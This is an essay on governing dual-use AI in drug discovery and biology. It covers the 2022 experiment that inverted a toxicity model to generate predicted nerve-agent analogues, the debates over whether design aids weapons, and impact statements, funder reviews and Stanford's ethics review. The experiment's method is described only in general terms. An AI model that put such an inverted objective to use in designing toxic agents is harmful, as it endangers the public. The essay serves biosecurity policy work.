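# Impact statements and policy dialogue as ways to govern dual-use AI research

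## Dual use in AI drug discovery and the toxic-molecule experiment

Dual-use research, tools and knowledge are made for good ends but can also be used to cause serious harm. The World Health Organization describes such work as "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm" (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024). Drug discovery is a clear example because chemists looking for medicines need to know which molecules are poisonous, and AI software now does much of the searching.

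One proposed remedy is for researchers to write an impact statement describing the likely good and bad effects of their work on society. A dual-use impact statement covers only deliberate misuse: who could misuse the work, how easily, and what the researchers did about it. Funders, publishers and institutional review boards (IRBs) would read the statements. IRBs are the committees that must approve research on human subjects at a university, hospital or company. Industry, academia and government would also discuss misuse regularly.

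Governments already have a narrower label, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. In the United States, the label has mostly meant laboratory work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Much AI drug discovery is in silico research, done wholly by computer, and is subject to lighter rules. The White House issued a new policy on high-risk life-sciences research in July 2026. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even on software that could design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country takes part. An IRB would not ordinarily review such a project either, because it has no human subjects.

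In a generative drug-discovery program, a generator proposes molecules and predictive models score them. One model might estimate how strongly a molecule will act on a protein involved in a disease, and another how poisonous it will be. The program combines the scores, steers the generator towards molecules like those that scored well, and repeats the process. After the last round, chemists choose a few of the highest-scoring molecules to make and test.

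As von Csefalvay explains in *A different shade of grey* (2022), a toxicity model infers from a library of compounds with known effects which chemical structures tend to be associated with harm. Its scores are therefore estimates based on past experiments. A filter that rejects poisonous molecules has to identify them, so anyone who has the filter can also use it to find the most toxic ones. Toxicity counts against a molecule only because the programmers gave it a negative weight.

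### The 2022 experiment

In 2014 Switzerland began Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series that follows how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, at Spiez, convenes it every two years; *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* gives its history. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers invited the company to speak about how somebody might misuse AI drug discovery software like its own.

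Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had no answer ready. The company had built toxicity models and worked on Ebola and neurotoxins without the question coming up. "The thought had never previously struck us", they wrote in a March 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, co-written with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez laboratory. Ekins reproduces its opening page in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

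The company's generator normally rewards predicted activity against a biological target and penalises predicted toxicity. For the talk, the team made it reward predicted toxicity as well, and steered it towards compounds like the known nerve agents. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina told Scientific American. Some medicines for Alzheimer's disease act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, and the company had already used the program to look for such medicines.

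In less than six hours, on a computer the company already owned, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, which the team recognised by comparing them with public databases. Others were new, and the model predicted they would be more toxic than publicly known agents.

Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and they stopped there, without even narrowing down the list by computer. Nobody synthesised any of the molecules, so every claim about toxicity in the study is a model's prediction. King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), nevertheless describes the software as generating 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic".

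The four authors recommended, among other things, impact statements in applications to funders and review boards, because they had overlooked the potential for misuse themselves. They wrote that scientists in their field get no training in thinking about misuse, and that "it is not even required for machine learning research".

### Whether a predicted poison is a weapon

Within weeks, Von Csefalvay published a reply that remains a useful statement of the technical objection. He disputed that the result brings anyone closer to a weapon, but not the result itself. He wrote that practically anybody who has done computational chemistry for drug design knows that a program built to lower toxicity will also raise it if somebody inverts the goal.

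Von Csefalvay based part of his case on how often drug candidates fail. Many do well in laboratory tests, and some even in clinical trials, but can't be made affordably in quantity. Others fail in the body for reasons that no model predicted. A list of predicted poisons should shrink in the same way. A toxicity score also leaves out other properties that matter in a weapon, which has to survive storage, spread when used, and not persist so long that it makes the ground unusable for the attacker. A less lethal substance with these properties can be the better weapon. Von Csefalvay also doubted that attackers would want new agents, because existing ones kill effectively, existing antidotes would probably work against new agents of the same type, and using a known agent makes it easier to deny responsibility.

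Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before somebody had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, answered that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work of someone with the means to continue it.

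On synthesis, the experimenters pointed out that many companies will make a molecule to order. In a passage quoted by King's College London, they called this market "poorly regulated, with few if any checks" against new and extremely toxic compounds. If that is right, a person with a list of structures does not need a laboratory. But the experiment did not test this claim, which also does not address stability or delivery. The US has since tightened controls on a related market, synthetic DNA. Since 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-sciences funding have been required to buy it only from certified suppliers, who must check both customer and sequence. That policy does not cover custom chemistry of the kind the experimenters worried about.

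Von Csefalvay's argument about weapons is the stronger one, because the experiment produced no evidence about any step after design, and design may never have been what held attackers back. His other point, that the trick was obvious to everyone in the field, is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own account. They were specialists with decades of experience, and they had not thought of it until the organizers of an arms-control conference contacted them. That is probably the more important finding for anyone deciding whether researchers should have to write about misuse, and it doesn't depend on whether any of the 40,000 molecules would work.

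### What AI adds to design

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, mentions the 2022 result in one sentence, as an "early demonstration". Since 2022, the most advanced work has moved from small molecules to proteins and whole genomes.

Developers train biological AI models mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. Like a toxicity filter, these models can be used for both helpful and harmful purposes. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies to bind tightly to a flu virus, but that someone could instead use to improve a virus's binding to human cells. These models also replace some laboratory trial and error by predicting results that researchers once had to get from experiments.

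Researchers used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified viral genome from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues call the first case of generative design at the scale of a genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Such viruses have a medical use, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes AI-assisted work on ones that attack drug-resistant bacteria. The review also mentions Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute that works across DNA, RNA and proteins.

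Forbidding such work has little appeal because its benefits are large. Scientists isolated the first American antibodies against Covid-19 from the blood cells of infected patients. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) forecasts that researchers will increasingly design antibodies by computer from a virus's genetic sequence, without waiting for patients to recover. AI can already predict the structure of a new viral protein in hours, whereas in 2020 the first structure of the coronavirus spike was published six weeks after the sequence was released.

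AI-generated designs still fail often, so researchers have to make and test them, though Bengio and colleagues judge that the tools speed up research overall. Predictions also vary in reliability. AlphaFold 3, a widely used model of protein structure, is less reliable on proteins that are scarce in its training data. According to *Transforming the Landscape of Drug Innovation in AI Era*, these include many human membrane proteins and several protein families that matter for medicine.

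How much a good design helps an attacker depends on what the design is for. The National Academies committee saw "significant bottlenecks" between an AI-designed sequence for a pathogen and an actual pathogen, but far less of a bottleneck for a single protein, such as an antibody or a toxin. Virologists have tended to be sceptical about the pathogen case. Those interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* (2025) asked why AI should be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous when scientists cannot do it routinely, though they expected the tools to improve.

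In chemistry, one of von Csefalvay's objections has weakened. He wrote in 2022 that no model could reliably judge whether a given molecule could be made at a sensible cost. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, have since reviewed the tools that plan chemical syntheses. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they found that AI was speeding up the search for workable routes and helping to predict toxicity. They warned that misuse of these tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals, though this assessment rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risk than to biological risk.

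Access has widened as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of 57 leading tools that analysts examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The last percentage is based on a small group. Bengio and colleagues put the share of leading tools with high misuse potential at 23%, which would be about 13 of the 57, with about eight of those fully open. A separate survey they cite, of 375 biological tools, found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. Developers are also adding chat interfaces to design software so that untrained people can use it. Specialists already had easy access in 2022, when Ekins and the other experimenters wrote that their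 generator was based on open-source software anyone could get.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

Sceptics have mostly pointed to the need for laboratory skill. Peppin and colleagues argued in late 2024 that information and design are only early steps in a long process, and that the studies then available showed no clear advantage for a chatbot over an internet connection. The models in those studies are long out of date. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that one model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also reported one trial in which AI without safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for weapons-related tasks.

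Troubleshooting on paper is easier to test than laboratory work. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Participants attempted hands-on tasks modelled on recovering a virus from genetic material, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Overall success did not differ significantly between the groups. Many readers took this as proof that biology requires practical laboratory experience.

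Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks and found a less reassuring explanation. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and 12 of those succeeded, a rate of 21%, which suggested that most had failed at the physical lab work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had started the lab work with a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. Much of the failure came earlier, at a step done entirely on a computer, where the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect, though this is still a forecast about how novices would perform, based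 on the models' better advice.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that carried out the reanalysis with the think tank RAND, go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

AI agents are uneven experimenters. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five leading agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although they often showed the relevant knowledge after a one-sentence hint. Because there were only 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the 41% score is uncertain, with a range of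 roughly 33% to 49%.

Some AI agents now run laboratory equipment too. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and carry it out. Turner points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) that people still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and stepped in when machines failed. The demonstrations involved DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and they do not establish that a novice could do anything dangerous there. The OPCW advisers likewise found that automated chemistry is still concentrated in advanced research settings, though commercial platforms are spreading. Turner considers AutoDNA significant because the person requesting an experiment no longer needs to be skilled, even though the system still depends on people who are.

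## What the proposals ask of authors, review boards and funders

If laboratory skill is becoming a weaker barrier to misuse, more depends on what researchers do with their tools before releasing them. In their 2022 commentary, Ekins and his colleagues addressed most of their recommendations to researchers and the institutions around them. They wanted scientific societies, such as the Society of Toxicology and the American Chemical Society, to hold conference discussions of misuse with industry, academia and policymakers. Companies would agree on a code of conduct for training staff and securing software, inspired by the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. They also proposed that developers offer published models through an online interface and release code and data only on request. A hotline would let people report anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine, and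 universities would teach ethics to computing students as well as science students.

The four authors were vaguer about impact statements than later summaries suggest. King's College London says they recommended that such statements "become part of applications to funding bodies and review boards". In the commentary itself, they pointed to a recent discussion of such requirements and wrote that more visibility would help raise awareness. They did not specify what a statement should contain, who should judge it, or what should happen if it was poor.

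They published a longer list of ten items in the *Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling* in February 2023, and Ekins reproduces it in his slides. Four items concern guidance and training, including advice from AI ethics institutes and courses that teach company scientists to recognise dual use. Four concern control of the software: a human in the loop, waiting lists, a controlled interface, and training on encrypted data that nobody has to decrypt. The other two are disclosure of dual-use potential in publications, and regulation that limits access to tools, knowledge and expertise.

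A disclosure in a publication comes after the work is finished. Ekins now wants researchers to assess benefits and risks before they start, and to ask whether they should do the work at all. He asks the same about his own experiment ("should it have even happened?"), though he notes that publishing it got more people to engage with dual use.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of demanding such statements came from computer science. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted online in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed that peer reviewers insist on a serious discussion of negative impacts in every paper and grant proposal. Writing as members of an academy within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, they argued that computing researchers already make claims about society when they promise that their work will cut costs or improve health.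 Leaving out the harms is therefore a failure of rigour, they argued, like medical researchers reporting what a treatment cures but ignoring its side effects.

Authors already predict the benefits of their research, and often base funding requests on those predictions. Proponents of impact statements gave this as an answer to the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology.

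Under the proposal, reviewers could reject a paper for misrepresenting its impacts, but not for being harmful. Hecht and colleagues thought that conferences should publish even work that everybody agrees will do more harm than good, provided the authors are open about it. Universities would penalize such work later, when deciding on jobs and promotions, as they do plagiarism. Hecht and colleagues were stricter about grants, because they saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research that would hurt them.

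Authors would have to discuss only "reasonable" impacts. Hecht and colleagues suggested, as a lenient first test, that authors cover any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. This test would have missed the toxic-molecule problem, since almost nobody had publicly discussed the misuse of drug-discovery software before 2022. Most of their examples concern familiar harms such as low pay, lost jobs, energy use and loss of privacy. A test based on news coverage works worst for deliberate misuse by a small number of people, which is harder to notice in advance.

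NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring impact statements in 2020. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) examined what such a rule could achieve. The 2022 commentary cited their discussion, and Carina Prunkl was one of the commentary's peer reviewers.

Proponents of impact statements expected four benefits. Researchers know the technical limits of their work and may foresee problems earlier than regulators do. Early warning gives researchers, companies and governments time to act. Authors may get into the habit of reflecting on consequences. A large collection of statements could also show where a field agrees and disagrees about risks.

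Most of the drawbacks they listed are ways a statement could be worse than none. A short section at the end of a paper can suggest that ethics is an afterthought, or that a computer scientist can easily work out a method's social effects. Authors under deadline pressure will spend their time on the research, especially if the statement hardly affects acceptance. Employers may prefer them to mention only minor risks. Readers may then feel reassured by a statement that leaves out the main danger. For dual-use work, I expect this false reassurance to matter most, because a reviewer who sees a completed section on misuse may stop looking for risks it omits.

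### Proposals for biology and medicine

More recent proposals offer researchers more help and ask more of institutions. *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024) is written for biomedical researchers who use AI. The project grew out of Stanford's ethics review of AI projects. According to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), researchers in that review were asking how to reduce the potential for misuse but "had no idea of what to do".

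The framework by Trotsyuk and colleagues covers three examples: drug discovery used to make toxic agents, synthetic medical data used to mislead, and patient monitoring used for surveillance. They recommend safeguards such as restricted access and audits of training data, and want researchers to consult others throughout a project. They also suggest procedures for stopping a project whose risks outweigh its benefits, which an impact statement alone cannot do.

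Prunkl (2024), in *AI meets biology*, argues for basic education in AI ethics and for rules that each research community adapts to its own needs. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University propose the most detailed scheme, in which an institution or funder would weigh the risks and benefits of certain biological AI models before anyone builds them. The scheme would start as voluntary and become mandatory if it proved workable.

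Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, call the focus on reducing risk reactive and urge policymakers to promote the benefits of biological AI as well, including by investing in public priorities. Hanke and colleagues also consider benefits in their proposed review, where a developer would have to show a clear, near-term use in public health and reviewers would ask whether a less dangerous approach could achieve the same thing. In that review, benefits serve to justify a risky model, whereas Lu and Lewis want governments to seek them out.

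### Four ways a statement could work

Few of these proposals explain how writing about misuse would make misuse less likely. It could do so in at least four ways, and each would give a requirement different expected effects.

One argument for impact statements is that writing them makes authors think about misuse. If so, some authors should change their projects even when nobody reads what they wrote, and a private questionnaire should work about as well as a published statement. The effect should be largest among people who have never considered misuse, and such people are easy to find. In the National Academies' workshop record *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, recalls that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined a US government advisory board on biosecurity.

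Thinking about the risks may not be enough, though, since the researchers at Stanford had already recognised the problem and still could not resolve it. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) raises a stronger objection, that scientists are liable to make mistakes when they analyse the risks of their own work. It argues that they should share the responsibility with others who are more likely to reach unbiased conclusions.

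A statement might also help by giving reviewers something to check. If so, most changes would probably occur in projects that reviewers question, and the same form would probably achieve little where nobody qualified reads it. Results would also depend on which board read the statement. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which IRB decisions varied widely, even though IRBs address a much better-defined question, the risk to human subjects. Imperiale thinks most people who review papers for security at the publication stage don't know what the concerns are.

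Impact statements could inform outsiders even if no author or reviewer changed anything. Governments, funders and other laboratories would learn which capabilities were coming, and their use of the statements should be visible, for example in citations or policy changes. This requires statements to be public, honest and specific. That is difficult for research that could be misused, because a precise public account of a danger can be an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information. Authors can therefore safely publish less about riskier work.

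Finally, a requirement could penalise careless work. If a bad answer can lose a grant or damage a career, researchers have a reason to choose safer projects, or to budget for safeguards, before they fill in any form. The effect would show up in the projects people propose. It should grow with the amount at stake, but so should evasion. Hanke and colleagues warn that lead researchers might not flag their own models if doing so could jeopardise future funding, and Imperiale describes authors trying one journal after another until one accepts their work.

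If a funder penalises applicants for admitting risks, they will probably disclose fewer in their impact statements, making the statements less useful to reviewers and outsiders. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a research data repository, suggested instead that researchers could formally register a risk analysis with a funder, institution or preprint server and get academic credit for it. Credit would make researchers more willing to write an analysis, but not necessarily an unfavourable one.

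### Free text, checklists and triggers

A free-text statement lets authors describe dangers that the form's designers did not anticipate, but it also lets them overlook larger impacts. Prunkl and colleagues describe a pilot by Owen and Goldberg, in which a British research council asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical concerns that might result from their work. Very few mentioned environmental impacts, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants complained of a lack of guidance and said they felt "out of their depth". Those who had dealt with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

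A checklist gives everyone the same specific questions, so authors know what to consider and reviewers can compare the answers. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested one for manuscripts, and Hanke and colleagues want a free "quick scan" tool for biological AI models, like those for laboratory work. But a checklist covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and ticking "no" takes no effort. Prunkl and colleagues expected very prescriptive guidance to produce boilerplate and very loose guidance to produce poor statements. Hecht and colleagues were less worried about boilerplate, because they thought it would still be better than no mention of harm.

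An "if-then" trigger imposes an extra duty on projects that meet a stated condition. Hanke and colleagues propose two triggers for their review. The first applies when developers can reasonably expect the model to have a "capability of concern", such as predicting changes that would make a virus more transmissible. The second applies when developers plan to train the model on pathogen data rated level 1 or above on the Biosecurity Data Levels. This proposed scale runs from 0 to 4 and classifies datasets by how much they could contribute to dangerous capabilities. The data trigger leaves less to the developers' judgement, because it is easier to establish what is in a dataset than what a future model will be able to do.

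In a tiered system, everyone answers trigger questions that identify higher-risk work, and most people can stop there. The few whose work is higher-risk must write a full statement describing which dangerous capabilities they expect, how likely and severe these are, whether the model would outperform those already available, and how openly they plan to release it. Reviewers then recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk.

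The main reason for tiering is that expertise is scarce. Hanke and colleagues note that a good reviewer needs to know about AI, biosecurity and national security, and few people know all three. Requiring full statements for every project would take up reviewers' time with harmless work and lead thousands of authors to write boilerplate. Hanke and colleagues expect their triggers to apply to only a small fraction of biological AI models.

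A tiered system can still fail at the first question, because authors usually answer it themselves and have the most to lose. Some workshop participants discussed registering all in silico research in advance, with a risk assessment even for the lowest tier. That would make it harder for authors to exempt themselves, but it would bring back much of the paperwork that tiering is meant to avoid.

Triggers also have to fit the type of risk. Hanke and colleagues designed theirs for pandemics, so one covers capabilities that make pathogens more dangerous and the other covers datasets about pathogens. As drafted, neither would have applied to the 2022 experiment, which used public data on small molecules. A scheme for drug discovery would need its own triggers, such as whether a model predicts severe toxicity and whether its developers plan to combine it with a molecule generator.

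Other triggers depend on what an AI system can do on its own. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that funders and institutions could require tests before deployment, limits on capabilities, and audit logs for AI agents with access to biological design, chemistry or automated experiments. It also proposes that a human explicitly authorise every physical experiment an AI initiates, and that review boards and remote laboratories adopt this as a baseline. These measures would go further than an impact statement, because audit logs record what happened rather than what somebody expected.

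### When the statement is due

Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that review boards and funders see a project before it starts, while conferences see it after it is finished. By then, authors can still reword the paper, withhold details or restrict access to a model, but they can't choose different training data without redoing the work. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that "the publication stage is way too late in the process". A journal's refusal also doesn't stop the authors from publishing elsewhere.

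There is also a technical reason to start early with AI models. One of the cheapest safeguards is to leave dangerous data out of the training set, as the developers of Evo 2 did with some viral sequences. Hanke and colleagues point out that developers have to decide on this before training. If they release a model for anyone to download, they can no longer add safeguards to the copies or monitor their use. Hanke and colleagues also consider early review fairer, because developers can plan and budget for security instead of facing heavy demands just before publication. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, also argues for measures early in the research process, reasoning that AI is difficult to govern.

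An early risk assessment has to be made with less information. Hanke and colleagues think this is manageable for biological models built for one purpose. EVEScape, for example, was designed from the start to predict which viral mutations can escape the immune system, so its developers could have assessed the risk before writing any code. Early assessment is harder for general models trained on many kinds of data. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which both funds and builds biological models, told the workshop that the risks of many advances are not apparent until people are using them.

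A toxicity filter falls between these cases, because its purpose is clear from the start but the danger comes only from reversing it. US National Institutes of Health grants had supported the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals software, so the team might have faced a question about negative impacts on a grant form before it received the conference invitation. But the team could easily have answered a general question by discussing inaccurate predictions. A more specific question, such as what would happen if somebody reversed the model's objective, would have made the danger much harder to miss.

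Hanke and colleagues suggest combining early and late review by having developers commit in advance to what they will do if the finished model turns out to be dangerous. For instance, developers might agree to offer only managed access (release to vetted users or through a controlled interface) if tests show the model can predict successful new variants of viruses outside its training data. They would make this commitment before they know the test results and before they have a finished model they are eager to publish. Someone would still have to run the tests and hold the developers to their commitment.

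### A worked statement

Suppose a university team plans a toxicity model for screening drug candidates. An empty dual-use impact statement might read:

> Our model will help researchers develop safer medicines and reduce animal testing. Like any powerful technology, it could cause harm if misused. We encourage all users to act responsibly and follow applicable laws and ethical guidelines.

A useful one, which the team drafts before training and completes before release, might read:

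> Someone could reverse our model's ranking and use it to look for poisonous molecules. This would take some training in computational chemistry, and the person would still have to make and handle a compound, which our model does not help with. Free models already do most of what ours does, but an early version of ours did better on one family of highly toxic compounds, which we have identified to the reviewers in confidence. That family matters little for drug design, so we removed it from the training data and trained the model again. Accuracy fell by one percentage point on drug candidates, and to the level of the free models on the removed family. We have not tested whether a user could restore the lost accuracy by adding the data back, so we will not offer the model for download. Registered users can submit molecules through a website, and we have budgeted for three years of monitoring.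 If an outside tester finds that a later version beats the free models on the removed family, we will restrict access to vetted institutions. A toxicologist from outside the project reviewed our plan before training and our test results afterwards.

The first version would fit almost any model in medicine and contains no claim that could turn out to be false, so a reviewer has nothing to check. With the second, a reviewer can ask for the test results, and a funder can find out later whether the website has any monitoring. The team reports two substantive changes, to the data and to the release, and how much one of them reduced accuracy. It also discloses a test it hasn't run, which is useful to everyone else even though it is awkward for the team. The team gives the most sensitive detail, the name of the family, only to the reviewers.

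Real statements can be specific too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of whether language models help beginners with biology tasks, includes one. In it, the researchers acknowledge that the hazard of publishing is that it draws attention to how a general-purpose model can make up for a lack of expertise that used to hold people back. They answer that concealing this would leave the people responsible for safeguards unprepared. Unlike the empty version, this gives readers a claim they can dispute. But the statement mostly defends the decision to publish. The researchers also had advice from staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and few drug-discovery teams have one to consult.

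## Requirements set by funders

Funders have more leverage than publishers because they can ask about misuse while the plan can still change and before they release any money. They also keep some power after the grant begins. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, considers stopping payments or ending a grant if an ethics review would change a project so much that it no longer merits support.

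Funders have less leverage over research that costs little. The toxic-molecule experiment took hours on a computer the company already owned, so no funder could have stopped it by withholding money.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 Stanford University began holding back some AI research grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of the scheme, which they designed and ran.

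Applicants submit a statement with their grant proposal, about a page long or several pages for larger projects. In the first part, they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that apply these principles to their own project. Applicants are instructed to consider what happens when somebody else builds on the work, or when a company outside their control copies it. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

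HAI first judges proposals on scientific merit and sends only those it wants to fund to a review panel. At least two academics then read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from a different discipline. The first panels drew on nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the score. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most.

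Every applicant receives the comments, which are anonymous to protect relations between colleagues. If the panel has little concern, the review ends there. Otherwise the applicants must reply, and one of the panel's chairs handles the exchange by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied. The panel then recommends the project to HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money. The panel can recommend against funding, but treats this as a last resort.

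In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten seed-grant proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. Applicants discussed dual use in ten of the 35 seed-grant statements, and panellists raised it in eight of their responses. For 26 of the 35 seed-grant projects, panellists raised at least one risk of some kind that the applicants had not mentioned.

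The panel could be lenient about misuse. One team planned to build remote-sensing models for sustainability research and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for mass surveillance. The team argued that such governments could already collect the data to train their own models, so the project added little risk. Panellists objected that naming a possible misuse "does not carry teeth", and that the team was assuming malicious users would prefer other datasets. They suggested further work and passed the project without asking for a reply.

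The panel was stricter with a team developing sensors to detect stress at work, which had said only that it would take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would stop repressive governments or employers from misusing the technology. The team explained how it would protect its own data, but not what would happen once somebody commercialised the sensors. The panel accepted a promise to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This may influence other developers, but it is not a substantive change, because it affects what the papers say rather than the data, methods, safeguards or release.

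### What researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. The review had influenced the design of their project, said 58% of respondents, including 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required.

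The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of the 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change that resulted from the review. One had reoriented a project on buildings around privacy, and another had changed how their project dealt with privacy and dual use. Six more expected the review to shape their work later, and five reported no change. The last researcher thought the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

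The survey's 58% is much higher than the quarter of interviewees, perhaps because the survey asked about influence, which can include thinking harder about a plan without changing it. The survey also relied on what researchers reported to the university whose institute had just funded them. There was no control group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes or habits beforehand. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been unusually interested in ethics, since a few said they had applied because of the review. But the survey left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back, so it may have missed some of the biggest changes. The interviews also ended in February 2021, when many projects had barely begun.

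There is good evidence that a university can run such a review without driving applicants away, but only weak evidence on how often the review makes research safer. In a better test, independent readers would compare each plan before and after review, then check at the end of the grant whether the team had kept its commitments.

One engineer said the team decided to spend two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because they knew a panel would read their statement and did not want to be embarrassed by missing an obvious harm. If this is typical, teams think more about harms when somebody qualified will read their statement, and a private questionnaire would achieve less.

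The ESR team gave a later account in a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). By November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias at 80%. From the second year, the instructions listed the issues that panellists raised most often, which would lead more applicants to mention them, so these figures do not necessarily mean that projects had become more dangerous. The letter gives counts of risks and describes safeguards that teams proposed, but does not report how many teams put them in place. No later study appears to have compared reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones.

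The letter includes a case very close to the toxic-molecule experiment. A team applied for money to build an algorithm that would predict the toxicity of new chemicals. The examples of risks in the instructions for the statement helped the researchers realise that somebody could use their tool to find and develop toxic chemicals. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. That request led to the framework by Trotsyuk and colleagues.

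In this case, a funder's form led the researchers to consider, before they began work, the question that had never occurred to the team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Neither the researchers nor the panel had a ready solution to the problem. This is only one example, reported by the people who run the scheme.

### The Bio Funders Compact

The ESR applies only to Stanford's own grants. Bernstein and colleagues argue that this protects academic freedom because researchers can still seek money elsewhere, but it also lets a team avoid the review by choosing a different funder. An agreement among funders to require similar reviews would make that harder.

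In June 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, launched the *Bio Funders Compact*, an agreement for research funders, with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Signatories promise to review biosecurity and biosafety before funding a project and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. They also promise to write an implementation plan, put a person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders.

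Each funder decides how to carry out these promises. The compact suggests grant contracts that require researchers to report accidents and any change of plan that creates new risks. The contracts would also let the funder review publications and, after a serious violation, suspend payments. The compact also suggests inspecting laboratories. These are examples, and a funder can sign without adopting all of them.

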